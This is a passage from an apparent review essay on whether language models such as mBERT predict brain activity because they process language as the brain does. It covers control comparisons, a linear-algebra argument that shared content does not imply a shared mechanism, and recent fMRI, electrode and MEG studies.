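The fixed vectors came from FastText, a program that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so "bank" gets the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money. FastText also has no layers that build up the meaning of a sentence. If it predicts brain activity as well as mBERT does, a high score for mBERT is not evidence that mBERT processes sentences as the brain does.

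The hidden states of mBERT changed considerably from layer to layer, but the brain scores hardly did. The layer that best predicted a brain region was fairly stable when the researchers resampled participants within one language, but the regions where it was most stable differed between languages. GPT-2 gave similar results. A larger model, Mistral, showed bigger differences between layers, but only in some regions and without a simple progression.

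But these are weak grounds for rejecting the four explanations altogether. Average scores in the brain's large-scale networks peaked between 0.016 and 0.038, so no layer could score much higher than another. The researchers gave mBERT only one sentence of context at a time, about 15 words, and the story has simple grammar. Context did help in a fairer comparison within mBERT. In 46 of the 416 regions, the last layer explained activity that the initial word vectors did not. De Varda and colleagues, who tested more and larger models, got the best predictions from middle and later layers.

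The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which mainly processes sound, so they may reflect the rhythm of speech rather than meaning. The procedure places each word's numbers at the moment the word is spoken. Even if a model gave every word the same number, the resulting signal would change when the narrator sped up or paused. Comparing mBERT with such a model would show how much of mBERT's score comes from rhythm.

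### Shared content or a shared mechanism

A simple calculation shows why good linear predictions do not require a shared mechanism. Let the list $c$ describe the meaning of a passage. Suppose that the language model's hidden state $x$ and the brain's response $y$ both contain this information, along with other things:

$$x = Bc + d \qquad\qquad y = Ac + e$$

An encoding model can predict $y$ if it finds weights $W$ for which $WB = A$ and $Wd = 0$, since then

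$$Wx = WBc + Wd = Ac$$

Such weights exist if the parts of the meaning have separate directions in the hidden state and the unrelated information $d$ lies in other directions. The calculation does not depend on how the model or the brain arrived at $c$, even if one looked it up in a table and the other computed it from the sentence.

Weights fitted to English work for Korean only if $A$ and $B$ are about the same in both languages, at least for the parts of the meaning that affect the recorded activity. Transfer between languages is therefore much better evidence of a shared code than a high score within one language, though different mechanisms could still produce that code.

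In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) makes a similar argument against Nastase and colleagues, who suggest that language models could provide a "fully mechanistic model" of language. Murphy accepts that alignment with the brain can narrow down the possible mechanisms, but denies that it can identify one. That seems right, and Yang and colleagues' FastText result illustrates the problem.

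Controls can at least show which content is responsible. One method is to compare the variance that two sets of predictors explain together with the variance that the simpler set explains alone:

$$U = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}$$

$U$ is what the language model adds. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Mesgarani, 2026) applied this method to models trained on speech, using recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of people listening to a podcast. Simple features of the sounds, grammar and meaning accounted for most of the match between the models and the brain. The models also captured some aspects of meaning that lower-level features of speech could not explain.

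Another control keeps the words the same and changes the meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain identical words, so a model can't match the difference in the brain's responses from word meanings alone. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports an fMRI study in which language models organised such sentences differently from the brain. This suggests that the usual match between models and the brain comes more from individual words than from how they combine.

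Researchers can also study bilingual people to look for a shared operation instead of shared content. *A Shared Neural Mechanism for Abstract Grammatical Computations across Languages in Bilinguals* (Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta, 2026) recorded the brain's magnetic fields, which change within milliseconds, while Spanish–English bilinguals produced singular and plural nouns. The study separated the change in number from the change in sound and concluded that both languages use the same mechanism to form plurals. This is closer to evidence about processing than a brain score is, but the study only recorded brain activity and did not intervene on it, as activation patching does in a language model.
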